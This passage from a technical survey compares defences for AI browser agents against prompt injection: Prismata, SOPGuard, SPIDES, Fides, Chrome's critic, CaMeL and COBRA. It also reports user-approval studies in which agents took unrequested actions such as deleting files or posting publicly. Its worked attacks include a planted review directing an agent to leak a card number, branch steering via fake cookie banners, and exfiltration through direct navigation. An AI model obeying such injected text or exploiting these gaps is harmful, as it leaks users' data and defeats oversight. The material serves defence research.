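The password button shows why provenance alone is not enough. The shop's developer wrote it, so the labeller has no basis for restricting it, and only the gate identifies it as unnecessary for Alice's task. The gate might approve the sponsored link to a bow tie, but the labeller identifies it as an advertisement.

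### Three positions for Eve's text

Villa and colleagues call a label "injection-free" if no untrusted content on the element's path influenced the decision. Because Prismata takes the lower of the two permissions, one injection-free label is enough to limit what an attacker can gain. Whether Eve can influence both decisions depends on where her text is relative to the control she wants the agent to use.

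In Case 1, Eve's text is off the path. Her review tells the agent to reset Alice's password, but the path to the password-reset button runs through the header and the account menu. The gate classifies the button as outside the task without having the review in its input, and Prismata disables the button. The agent may still read the instruction and try to follow it, but the enforcement code will reject the click. The "Reply" button in the example also falls under Case 1, since Eve's text is only a sibling of the button and so is not on its path.

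In Case 2, the path contains untrusted text, but a cue comes before it. Eve wants the agent to send her a private message, and her display name is on the path to the "Send message" button. The gate receives the name and might be misled by it. However, the labeller has already stopped at "customer-reviews" and made everything below it read-only. The more restrictive decision applies, so the button stays disabled. Villa and colleagues use a similar example with a messaging feature whose path contains Alice's own display name.

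In Case 3, the path contains untrusted text with no cue before it. Suppose the shop's software generates meaningless class names and nothing else identifies the section as reviews. The gate and the labeller may then both read Eve's display name before deciding what the agent can do with "Send message". If the name misleads both, the agent can send the message.

Even then, Eve's attack may fail because either model may judge the button correctly despite the instruction. The attack can also only affect controls whose paths contain her text, so her display name cannot affect the password button, whose path lies elsewhere in the tree.

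### The survey of 5,664 pages

Villa and colleagues surveyed 5,664 real pages to measure how often Case 3 occurs. Half came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, with one page from each of 2,832 popular domains. The other half came from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded browsing tasks that includes pages captured partway through a task.

One language model marked the elements supplied by users, hosted parties or external sources. A second model read the path to each one and looked for the first sign that third-party content would follow. The researchers then checked whether the paths led to anything the agent could use, such as a link, form field or button.

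| Paths counted | Number | Share of all untrusted paths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All paths to untrusted content | 90,408 | 100% |
| Those that lead to something actionable | 1,086 | 1.2% |
| Those that also lack a warning cue | 94 | 0.10% |
| Those left after excluding ordinary links | 15 | 0.017% |

The last step excludes 79 links. Villa and colleagues argue that links within a site are low-risk because opening one sends a GET request, which should not change anything on a site that follows good practice. They exclude links to other sites because cross-site prompting, as they define it, stays within one site.

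The figure of 15 therefore depends on sites handling GET requests properly, and it leaves out the risk that an agent follows a link to an attacker's site. The paper's attack tests used pop-ups to lure the agent to such a site, and Prismata reduced the average success rate of these attacks from 85.5 to 0.7 percent. The count of 94 is a better guide for readers concerned about both kinds of harm.

All these numbers depend on the language models' annotations. The researchers refined the first model's instructions by checking pages manually, but they report no error rate for either model. Even a small error rate could matter, because the remaining share is only one in a thousand. If the first model mistook a user's text for the developer's, that path would be left out of the count. Prismata's labeller could make the same mistake on a live page.

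The second model's task may also have been easier than the labeller's. It searched for cues on paths that the first model had already identified as leading to third-party content, whereas the labeller has to recognise a cue with no information about what comes next.

The percentages are shares of ordinary content and also don't measure the probability of an attack, because Eve can look for a position above a control she wants to misuse. Most of the 90,408 paths lead to text with no control beneath it, and adding more such text would lower the percentages without making any site safer. Of the 1,086 paths that led to something actionable, 94 (8.7 percent) had no warning cue.

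Alice's safety depends on whether shopping.com has even one such position that Eve can write in. Villa and colleagues also analysed their results by site and found that most sites met their conditions for nearly all untrusted paths. But an attacker can choose one of the exceptions, or use a rare exposed position on a site that mostly meets the conditions.

The 94 paths come from at most 94 of the 5,664 pages (1.7 percent), and the 15 from at most 15 pages (0.3 percent). The share of vulnerable sites could be higher, because the Common Crawl half contains only one page from each domain, and a site with a well-labelled homepage might have an exposed comment form on another page.

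Sites also reuse the same structure on many pages. Villa and colleagues measured this reuse because it lets Prismata store a label and use it again, which saves time and money. Reuse could also help an attacker, since a weakness in a shared template could appear on every page that uses it.

### The informal proof and the navigation actions

Villa and colleagues combine these ideas in an informal proof that Prismata confines the agent. They argue that an attacker would have to influence the gate, influence the labeller or get around the enforcement code. Text off the path cannot influence the gate, and text after a warning cue cannot influence the labeller. Since Prismata applies the lower of the two models' permissions, an attacker would need to mislead both to gain more access. The remaining route is to get around the enforcement code.

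For that step, the proof assumes a closed set of actions, in which every action targets a page element by its identifier and none can run arbitrary code. If this is true, the enforcement code can look up the permission for anything the agent tries to do.

The statement about identifiers is wrong, because the paper's appendix lists five navigation actions that do not target an element: switching tabs, opening a new tab, going back, going forward and, in one configuration, going directly to a web address. The earlier system description is correct that navigation actions do not target page content.

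The first four seem to pose little danger because they lead to an empty tab or to a page that is already open or in the browser's history, and Prismata processes that page before the agent can use its controls. Going directly to an address is more serious because the agent writes the address itself. A hijacked agent could put private information in the address of an attacker's site, and the browser would send it before Prismata had a new page to filter. The paper describes no separate check on addresses.

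Prismata would still offer some protection if the agent went directly to a page's address. If Eve's review sent it to Alice's account settings, for example, the gate would process that page as usual and should disable the password controls.

The main experiments did not allow direct navigation. The appendix includes it only in the action set for WASP, the benchmark on which Zingrillo and colleagues tested COBRA. Explaining why the other four navigation actions are safe could therefore repair the proof for the agent in the main experiments.

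Extending it to other agents is harder. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) lists direct navigation among BrowserGym's standard actions, and so does *WorkArena* (2024), which Villa and colleagues cite for BrowserGym. The framework also offers clicks at screen coordinates and keystrokes that are not directed at a specified element. In its most basic form, it lets an agent run arbitrary Python code, although developers can restrict this.

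Both parts of the proof's claim depend on how the agent is configured. A developer using Prismata with a wider set of actions would have to remove the unsafe ones or check them another way, such as with a request filter like ceLLMate's, which could block an unapproved address.

The proof also concerns whether an attacker influenced a decision, not whether the decision was correct. The gate might mistakenly decide, without any influence from Eve, that Alice needs her account settings to order a bow tie. Prismata would then leave the settings enabled, and Eve's review could direct the agent to them.

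### Checking the labels against an expert

Villa and colleagues tested the labeller's accuracy by comparing it with a human expert in web security and development. They chose 20 captured pages from WebArena, a test environment with working copies of several kinds of website. Four pages each came from GitLab, a map site, a Reddit-style forum, a shop and the shop's administration pages. None contained an attack. The expert needed about an hour per page.

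The researchers put the expert's labels into Prismata in place of the model's and compared which elements remained available to the agent. They used two main measures:

- Precision is the share of elements available under the model's labels that were also available under the expert's. Low precision weakens security because the agent receives elements that the expert would have withheld.
- Recall is the share of elements available under the expert's labels that were also available under the model's. Low recall makes the agent less useful because it loses elements that the expert would have allowed.

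All six models tested had a precision above 93 percent. GPT-5.4-nano had the highest, at 98.69 percent, so about 13 in every 1,000 elements it allowed were ones the expert would have withheld. It also had the lowest recall, at 82.69 percent, so it withheld about one in six elements the expert would have allowed. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall, at 95.14 percent. The three open-source models tended to withhold harmless elements more often than they allowed ones the expert rejected.

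GPT-5.4-nano's precision was high on average and at least 95 percent on each of the five sites, so it was not much too permissive on any of them. Its recall was lowest on the map site, where the pages had fewer elements and each disagreement therefore had a larger effect.

These figures apply only to the labeller. The two versions of Prismata differed only in that component, so a mistake by the action gate would affect both and would not count as a disagreement. The study therefore does not show how often the gate approves a control that the task doesn't need. That matters in Case 1, where only the gate prevents Eve's review from leading the agent to the password button.

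The sample is also small, and a single expert labelled each page. Villa and colleagues limited it to 20 pages because long annotation sessions can cause fatigue and mistakes. They describe the expert's labels as a reference for comparison, not the definitive answer. Since the pages were benign, the results don't show how the labeller performs on text designed to mislead it, which it might encounter in Case 3. Villa and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on Prismata separately.

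They also caution that averages do not describe the worst case. Most elements on a page are useless to an attacker, so a labeller can agree with the expert on nearly all of them and still mislabel the one control that an attack requires. Other parts of Prismata might then contain the attack, but a high F1 score does not guarantee that they will.

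## Controlling the flow of data between sites

Because ceLLMate doesn't track where a request's contents came from, an agent with access to both Gmail and Amazon can copy a private email into an Amazon form.

The same-origin policy doesn't prevent this either, because it restricts only scripts. It doesn't stop a person from copying text from one tab to another, and an agent moves data the same way. The text of each page the agent reads stays in its interaction history, even after it opens another site. The model receives this history again at later steps. If the agent then types some of that text into a form, no script has crossed an origin, so the browser has nothing to block.

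Trail of Bits' main recommendation to browser developers is to extend the same-origin policy to agents, but the firm's strict version would also block many useful tasks. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a less strict mechanism, SOPGuard, in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*. It tracks the origin of each piece of text and intervenes only when the agent is about to write that text on a different site. They built it into BrowserOS, one of the browsers that Lee and colleagues tested.

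### Leaks with and without an attacker

An agent can move data to the wrong site without any attack. Wang and colleagues call this a passive violation. Suppose a page contains a text box and also embeds a frame from the user's email provider. The user asks the agent to summarise the page and put the summary in the box. The agent summarises everything it can read, including the email, and so gives the outer page data that the same-origin policy would have stopped that page from reading. BrowserOS did this in every test run. The researchers observed no such leaks when the agent visited two separate pages in turn, with no injected text on either.

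In a proactive violation, an attacker plants text on the destination page. For example, a user might ask the agent to check a flight booking, then ask it to comment on a Reddit post, where planted text leads the agent to include the booking details. The attacker may own the destination page or only be able to post on it. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can query the same browser and observe its actions and reasoning, but doesn't know its system prompt or the model's parameters.

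A check on the data itself can cover both proactive and passive violations. A detector for injected instructions could help only with proactive ones, because passive violations involve no injected text.

### How SOPGuard tracks an origin

SOPGuard keeps a database alongside the interaction history. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text in this database and labels it with the page's origin. It uses the browser's strict definition of an origin, so www.example.com and example.com count as different origins, as do the http and https versions of the same site.

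The agent often changes text before using it. It may summarise a page or calculate an average, and the result has to inherit the origins of whatever went into it. After each response, SOPGuard therefore prompts the agent's own language model to list any new pieces of data in the response and to identify the database entries from which each one derives. Ordinary code then combines the labels. If the model reports that a new item *r* derives from a set of entries *J*, the origins of *r* are the union of theirs:

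O(*r*) = ⋃ O(*j*), for every *j* in *J*

Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard looks for the same text in the database. If it finds no match, it uses the model again to infer where the text came from. SOPGuard allows the write if the label contains no origin other than the destination's. Otherwise, it pauses the write and opens a pop-up that names the origins and has "Approve" and "Deny" buttons.

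Comparing origins is deterministic, but propagating labels is not, because a language model decides what each piece of text derives from. Wang and colleagues considered a deterministic alternative that labels every output with the origins of all pages in the history. This would never miss a source, but once the agent had visited one site, almost anything it wrote on the next would trigger a pop-up, even if it used only text from the second site.

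They compared the model's inferences with human annotators' labels on tasks involving two to ten origins. The score is the number of origins that the model and the annotators both listed, divided by the number that either listed, so a perfect match scores 1. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955 at every number of origins. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini stayed above 0.9 on tasks with up to eight origins.

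Whether a mistake causes a leak depends on where the agent types the text. Suppose a sentence combines data from a bank and a shop, but the model reports only the shop as its source. SOPGuard would still stop the agent from typing the sentence on a forum, because the shop and the forum have different origins. But it would let the agent type the sentence on the shop's own site, which would then receive the bank data.

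### One thread, four possible writes

Suppose Alice's agent has looked up an order on shopping.com and is now reading a thread on a clothing forum, where she wants it to post a reply. The table shows what SOPGuard would do with different texts, assuming the model traces their sources correctly.

| Text the agent is about to type on the forum | Origins on its label | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A quotation from an earlier post in the thread | The forum | Goes through |
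| The delivery address from Alice's order | shopping.com | Paused for approval |
| A summary that draws on both the thread and the order | The forum and shopping.com | Paused for approval |
| A sentence that Alice wrote in her request | None | Goes through |

The delivery address might be there because Eve planted an instruction in the thread, or because Alice wants a friend on the forum to have it. SOPGuard doesn't distinguish between these cases and leaves the decision to Alice. The last row shows a limitation of SOPGuard, which creates labels only when the agent reads a page and so has no label for a card number that Alice included in her own request.

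SOPGuard also would not stop the original bow-tie attack, because Eve's review, the reply box and Alice's account page are all on shopping.com. If the agent reads the card number on the account page and types it into the reply box, the origins match and SOPGuard allows the write. Resetting the password wouldn't trigger the check either, unless it involved typing text from another site. SOPGuard would help if the card number came from Alice's bank, since the agent would then be moving data between two origins.

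### Fides and the idea of hiding data from the model

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, an earlier system designed for agents that work through named tools, such as one for sending email. Information-flow control attaches labels to data, and ordinary code checks the labels before each action. Fides propagates these labels without relying on a model's judgement.

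Fides gives data two labels. The integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything that combines trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both.

Fides gives a model's output the combined label of everything the model received, regardless of which inputs influenced it. This is much like the conservative rule that Wang and colleagues rejected. It also resembles Biba's low-water mark, and by itself it has the same drawback. Once the agent has read one untrusted email, all its later decisions count as untrusted.

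Costa and colleagues avoid this by hiding data from the main model. If a tool returns something that would make the label of the agent's context more restrictive, Fides stores it in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name. Suppose the user asks the agent to summarise the latest three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The main model passes the variable containing the emails to a second, isolated model that cannot use tools. Fides stores that model's summary in another variable, which the main model passes to the messaging tool. An instruction in one of the emails might distort the summary, but it cannot change the recipient, because the main model chooses the recipient and never receives the emails. Simon Willison proposed this division between two models in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern.

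In some tasks, what the main model should do depends on what a variable contains. The main model can open the variable, which makes the context's label more restrictive, or have the isolated model answer a question about it in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, which is too little to hold an injected instruction, so a policy may allow it even though it comes from untrusted text.

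Before each tool call, Fides can enforce two rules. Consequential actions must be based only on trusted data, and messages may go only to people allowed to read everything in them. With suitable policies, Fides stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. When the researchers turned the policy checks off, hiding untrusted data from the model was not enough to prevent practical attacks.

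The guarantee covers data the agent sends directly, not what an observer might infer from its behaviour. If the agent opens one of two web pages depending on the contents of a private email, the page's owner learns something about the email from the visit, even though the agent sent none of its text. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would block most of an agent's actions after it had used confidential data.

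### SPIDES and labels within a page

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on Fides, apply this approach to browsers in *SPIDES*. They argue that the same-origin policy suits agents poorly because it interrupts harmless transfers between sites and permits harmful ones within a site.

SPIDES and SOPGuard were compared on one harmless example and one harmful one. In the harmless example, the agent had to check whether a discount on a deal website was genuine by looking up the product's usual price elsewhere. SOPGuard requested approval in all 25 runs, because the agent had to carry the product's name from one site to the other. SPIDES needed no approval in 21 of the 25. In the harmful example, the risk was that a private message on a social network would lead the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. SOPGuard let this happen every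 time, because both pages were on the same social network, while SPIDES prevented it.

An email tool can give a system like Fides the sender of a message, but a browser usually gives it only the origin of a page's contents. SPIDES therefore relies on the user to list the sites whose operators they trust, and on those operators to label the elements of their pages. As in Fides, each element has an integrity label and a set of permitted readers, but in SPIDES the readers are the user and particular web origins. SPIDES treats content from unlisted sites as untrusted and public.

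Zverev and colleagues illustrate this with a shop page. The product name and price are trusted and public. A customer's review is untrusted. The saved card number is trusted, but only the user and the shop may read it. SPIDES starts with a trusted, public context and hides an element if revealing it would restrict that context further. In symbols, with *I* for integrity and *R* for the set of readers, it hides an element when

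(*I*context = Trusted and *I*element = Untrusted) or *R*context ⊄ *R*element

The review meets the first condition and the card number meets the second, so the main model initially receives a variable name in place of each. As in Fides, the model can open a variable or send it to an isolated model. If the main model opens the card number, its context becomes readable only by the user and the shop. If it opens the review, its context becomes untrusted and stays so.

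The other difficulty is that a click can do almost anything, from following a link to deleting an account. SPIDES applies a rule based on the type of action and the site it targets, without predicting the action's effect. An action that fails this test needs the user's approval.

| Action | Condition for proceeding without approval |
| --- | --- |
| Reading the page | None |
| Clicking, navigating or submitting text on a trusted site | Nothing untrusted has entered the context or the action's input |
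| Clicking, navigating or submitting text on any other site | The same condition, or the site may read all the data involved |
| Filling in a field or choosing an option without submitting, on any site | The same condition, or the site may read all the data involved |
| Running code in the page | SPIDES always blocks this |

The "or" in the table means that private data can go to any site if nothing untrusted has influenced the agent. Zverev and colleagues treat such a transfer as intentional, because no attacker could have caused it. This makes SPIDES less suitable than SOPGuard for preventing passive violations. If an agent in a trusted context misunderstands its task and copies Alice's address from one trusted site to another, SOPGuard should pause the write, but SPIDES has no rule against it.

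SPIDES assumes a more powerful attacker, who may run a website, post text or images on a trusted site, or control a frame such as an advertisement. Zverev and colleagues suppose that the attacker can dictate a model's output whenever the model receives untrusted content, so the protection doesn't depend on how well the model resists injections. But they trust the user, the browser, the model's provider and the software that runs the agent. They also assume that users have accounts only on listed sites, and that those sites label their content correctly and have defences against cross-site scripting.

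### Alice's order under SPIDES

Suppose shopping.com is on Alice's list and its developers have labelled the customer reviews as untrusted. Her agent can browse the shop without receiving Eve's text. It can pass the reviews to the isolated model to find the best-reviewed bow tie, but the answer comes back as another hidden variable. If the shop displays its own average ratings as trusted content, the agent can use those instead. Otherwise it has to open the variable to learn which product to buy, which makes its context untrusted.

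From then on, Alice must approve every click on the shop's site, including the ones that add the bow tie to the cart and place the order. If Eve's instruction has reached the main model through the variable, the agent may type the card number into the reply box, because shopping.com is one of the card's permitted readers. It still needs Alice's approval to click the button that posts the reply. The same applies to the password reset.

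SPIDES therefore stops both of Eve's attacks if Alice recognises the one approval request that has nothing to do with buying a bow tie. Unlike ceLLMate and Prismata, it does not itself compare an action with her task. Its sets of readers also cannot distinguish between people who use the same site, which Zverev and colleagues acknowledge can allow a leak within one origin.

The protection also depends on the shop's cooperation, as with ceLLMate's sitemaps. SPIDES treats unlabelled content on a listed site as trusted and public. If shopping.com hasn't labelled anything, Eve's review goes straight to the main model, and the agent can follow it without an approval request. Removing the shop from the list wouldn't help, because SPIDES would then treat Alice's account details as public and let the agent click anything on the site that involved only public data. Zverev and colleagues compare the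 labels to the accessibility information that many developers already provide, and expect little extra work for most sites. Prismata's labeller avoids this dependence by inferring who wrote each part of a page, but it can be wrong.

### Chrome's origin sets and its critic

Google announced a related design for Chrome in December 2025. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two sets of origins for each task. The agent may read pages from "read-only" origins, and it may also click and type on "read-writable" ones. If a page embeds a frame from an origin in neither set, Chrome withholds it from the model.

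The read-only and read-writable sets limit where data can go without tracking individual pieces of text. In the shopping-list task, Gmail could be read-only and Amazon read-writable. A hijacked agent could not then send the contents of a private email to the attacker's website. It could still type them into an Amazon form, though SOPGuard would pause that write.

Before Chrome's agent goes to a new site, a model checks whether the site is relevant to the task. This model receives no untrusted page content, so instructions planted in a review cannot reach it directly. Chrome also lets the agent open a web address written by its own model only if that address is known and public. This restriction deals with the direct navigation problem that Prismata would face in some configurations.

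A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action the agent proposes. It receives information about the action, but not the unfiltered page, and rejects the action if it doesn't serve the user's goal. Parker writes that this prevents the web from poisoning the critic "directly". The page may still influence the critic indirectly, because the model that proposes the actions has read the page, and the post doesn't specify which details of a proposal the critic receives.

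In the bow-tie example, the origin sets do not help against Eve, because the agent needs to read and click on shopping.com. The critic might flag posting a reply or resetting a password as unrelated to ordering a bow tie. Chrome also scans pages for injected instructions, and the agent "will try to pause" for the user before payments, messages and other consequential actions. The user must also confirm before the agent opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. Most of these protections depend on a model's judgement, unlike the enforcement of the origin sets.

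Google's first version tracked only the read-writable set. This may be why Gemini in Chrome could still read frames from other origins when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it a few weeks later.

Parker claims that the design limits leaks between origins and makes attacks difficult and costly, but not that it makes them impossible. He describes automated tests on malicious sites and says engineers use the attack success rate to judge changes, but he gives no figures. Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate a breach of the security boundaries.

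### Whether users read the prompts

All three browser designs leave some decisions to the user. Asking the user can prevent a leak only if they notice that something is wrong, and Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests for confirmation lead to fatigue and invite social engineering.

Experience with coding agents supports this concern. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that 47.7 percent of survey respondents believed they read permission requests carefully. One participant said there was no way to go through them all. The study also cites a report that users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 percent of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

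*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions went ahead under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. For instance, a request to run a short command may reveal nothing about the code in the script it runs.

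Clear wording doesn't solve the whole problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action, each with a plain description that included the recipient or amount where relevant. The table shows how many of them approved the seven unrequested actions.

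| Unrequested action | Approvals out of 34 |
| --- | --- |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 12 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 |
| Read private messages | 12 |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 11 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 |

Together, they approved 96 of 238 requests, or 40 percent. Excluding the fairly harmless phone call, they still approved about a third. The group spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

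Reducing the number of prompts did not make people stricter. Yan had another group set rules in advance for four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The options were "allow", "ask" and "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then received about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some of this group separately, and participants received prompts only for the types of action they had set to "ask".

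The simulation used no real accounts or money, so participants had less reason to be careful than they would at home, but no attacker was trying to deceive them. The agent's extra actions were often plausible ways of helping, whereas posting a card number under a review should look stranger. But an attacker could make a request look more ordinary, and Alice might see it among several legitimate ones.

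The evaluations of SOPGuard and SPIDES don't measure the risk that users will approve unsafe requests out of habit. Wang and colleagues define a transfer the user has approved as manual, so it doesn't count as a violation even if the user approved it without reading. Zverev and colleagues assume an ideal user who approves harmless requests and denies unsafe ones. In their tests, SPIDES required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task and SOPGuard required 0.22. SPIDES needs more because it also covers attacks within one site, but each additional request is another chance for a real user to approve one out of habit.

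The wording of the prompts may matter as much as their number. SOPGuard's pop-up shows the two origins, so Alice would know that the agent is moving data from shopping.com to a forum. Wang and colleagues don't mention whether it also shows the text being moved. If it doesn't, she couldn't tell whether she was about to share the name of a bow tie or her home address.

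## Fixing the plan before the agent reads the page

In SOPGuard, SPIDES and Chrome, a model can still choose a step after untrusted text has reached it, and the defence then checks the step. Another approach has a model write the whole plan when it has seen only the user's request. The best-known version, CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, March 2025), is for agents that use named tools. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to agents that operate a screen.

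### CaMeL's two models

Like Fides, CaMeL pairs a planning model with an isolated model that has no tools. The planner in Fides produces one step at a time. According to Foerster and colleagues, CaMeL's planner writes a complete program before anything runs, using only the user's request and the list of tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program and calls the isolated model whenever a line needs information from untrusted text.

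If shopping.com offered suitable tools, a simplified program for Alice's task could look like this:

```
products = search_shop("bow tie")
for each product in products:
    reviews = get_reviews(product)
    score[product] = ask_isolated_model("Rate these from 1 to 5", reviews)
best = the product with the highest score
place_order(best)
```

A model reads Eve's review only when the program runs the line that rates the reviews. The program has no line that posts a reply or resets a password, and nothing the isolated model returns can add one. This property is called control-flow integrity, which means the planner alone determines which calls run, in what order and under what conditions.

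The guarantee does not cover the values that pass through the program. Eve's text could raise the score of a bow tie she sells, and Alice's agent would then order it. In an email task, an injected message could supply the wrong recipient's address. CaMeL limits this with capabilities, which are tags much like Fides's labels, and with policies that check the tags before a tool runs. Foerster and colleagues point out that someone who knows the application has to write these policies by hand.

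Both the plan and the policies depend on tools with known meanings. The planner can write "place_order" in advance only if it has a description of that tool. Clicks expose both to the semantic gap, because the effect of a click depends on the page.

### Writing the branches in advance

Foerster and colleagues' planner never sees the screen, so it has to anticipate what might appear there. It writes a program with many branches, and observations made while the program runs only select among them. The researchers call their planning method NOVA. It has three stages:

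- Observe: an isolated vision model summarises the screen or reads the page's elements.
- Verify: an isolated model compares that summary with a condition the planner wrote earlier, such as "a cookie banner is visible". The interpreter uses the answer to choose a branch.
- Act: the isolated vision model finds the coordinates of the element described in the plan, and the interpreter clicks or types there.

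The planner's standing instructions cover routines that recur in most browser tasks, such as closing a cookie banner or retrying a failed click. Even so, the plans average 213 lines and 40 branches, and about half of their steps are fallbacks that go unused in a given attempt. CaMeL's plans average 52 lines and four branches on AgentDojo, the benchmark of named tools on which Costa and colleagues tested Fides.

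Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies because they saw no practical way to write them for clicks. Their results therefore apply only to control-flow integrity.

### How much ordinary work the agent could still do

The design was tested on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in desktop programs and the Chrome browser. Three agents first ran without the defence, with up to 15 steps per task. The defended version of each agent then attempted the tasks that its undefended version had solved.

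| Model that reads the screen | Tasks solved without the defence | Solved again with one plan | Solved again with up to five plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (42%) | 39 (65%) |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (29%) | 48 (63%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28%) | 62 (57%) |

The paper's headline claim that the defence retains up to 57 percent of a frontier model's performance comes from the last cell, which counts a task as solved if any of five independent plans worked. With one attempt per task, the figure would be closer to 28 percent, unless the agent could tell beforehand which plan would succeed. The comparison also somewhat understates how well the defence performs, since an undefended agent would probably not solve all 109 tasks again on a second run.

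The paper also reports a 19 percent improvement for small models, but that figure comes from comparing three attempts by the defended UI-TARS agent with one by the undefended agent. On the 339 tasks that OSWorld can score automatically, the defended agent solved 51 on its first attempt and the undefended agent solved 60, even though the defended agent had the help of a much larger planning model.

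The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of screen model. On the same 60 tasks, all three screen models reached between 65 and 68 percent within five plans. In a comparison of nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 did best, completing 12. Better planners may narrow the gap with undefended agents, but those agents have improved too. The undefended Claude agent in Foerster and colleagues' test scored 38 percent, whereas Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86 percent in August 2026, with up to 100 steps per task.

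In a newer comparison, Zingrillo and colleagues gave COBRA, their system that also plans in advance, and an ordinary agent five attempts each. They used a version of OSWorld in which agents can call some named tools. With Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles, COBRA completed 140 of 361 tasks, about three-quarters of the 184 that the ordinary agent completed using the same model.

### Branch steering

A page cannot add a step to a plan written in advance, but it can influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Suppose Alice's plan includes a branch for closing a cookie banner. If an advertisement looks like a cookie banner, the vision model may mistake it for one and return its position. The agent then follows the planned step and clicks the advertisement, which opens an attacker's site.

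The first demonstration used a fake cookie notice in an advertising banner. The second altered the pixels of a banner on a screenshot of drugs.com so that UI-TARS chose the link to a particular drug instead of the one the task required. Both used selected pages, so they do not give a success rate for websites in general.

Foerster and colleagues also tested two ways of checking the vision model's answers. The first, comparing the answer with the page tree, caught the fake notice in a standard image banner, where the page tree labels the frame as an advertisement, but missed it in a banner built from the advertiser's own HTML. The second uses another, independent model to examine the screenshot and the answer. That model had trouble telling fake notices from real ones without also blocking ordinary tasks. The altered pixels got past both checks. They conclude that such checks are probabilistic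 and do not extend the guarantee.

Zingrillo and colleagues, including Foerster, later built STEER-Bench to measure branch steering more systematically. The benchmark has 101 tasks in areas such as bank transfers and warehouse logistics. On the cases that a general agent could run, attacks succeeded 89.5 percent of the time against the earlier two-model design and 94.4 percent against an ordinary agent, so planning in advance made little difference to this kind of attack.

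COBRA attaches limits to each branch before the agent sees any page. A branch for closing a cookie banner might be allowed to contact only the shop's domain, and a branch for placing an order might be allowed to send only certain values. Filters on the browser's requests and on tool calls enforce these limits, which expire when the program leaves the branch. COBRA blocked all 199 attack cases in the benchmark and wrongly blocked a legitimate action in four of the 138 harmless cases. The same team designed the defence and the benchmark, and it counted an attack as successful only if a forbidden request or tool call got through. The result shows that the limits work where someone can express them as restrictions on requests and tool calls.

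A fixed program can also go wrong without taking a different branch. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on Foerster and colleagues' design, run on a copy of a Reddit-style forum. The plan was to upvote a particular post. Although the program ran exactly as written, the agent downvoted a different post in four of five runs because content on the page misled the model that locates buttons.

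### The dispute over web tasks

Villa and Tan, citing earlier work, write that systems like CaMeL struggle with web tasks that depend on data because they have to plan every action in advance. Their own system, Prismata, instead derives permissions from each page as the agent reaches it.

Meng and colleagues instead object that Foerster and colleagues' design still assumes tools with clear meanings. The misdirected upvote supports this objection, and Foerster and colleagues give the same reason for leaving out policies. Meng and colleagues also claim that ceLLMate "explicitly neutralizes" branch steering by filtering requests. That is true when the wrong branch leads to a forbidden request, such as a visit to an attacker's domain. But if Eve steers the agent into ordering the wrong bow tie, the shop receives an ordinary order, which Alice's policy allows. Zingrillo and colleagues add that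 a filter without a plan cannot determine when a permission should expire.

Foerster and colleagues answer the doubts about planning with their OSWorld result, which they take as evidence that computer tasks depend less on live observation than they appear to. Several later studies bear on this question. Choudhary and colleagues ran Foerster and colleagues' design on WebArena, the test environment with working copies of websites. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, analysed WebArena's tasks without running an agent. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, then built an agent called Baya, which writes its program using named operations for each site.

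| Study | What the planner works with | Tasks | Live websites | Completed with a plan made in advance | Completed by an ordinary agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foerster and colleagues | Clicks and keystrokes | 339 on OSWorld, mostly in desktop programs | A few | 15.0% (UI-TARS, one attempt) | 17.7% |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Clicks and keystrokes | 400 on WebArena | None | 13.2% | 55.1% |
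| Chow and colleagues | Named operations for each site | 581 on a corrected WebArena | None | 77.8% | 55.1% |

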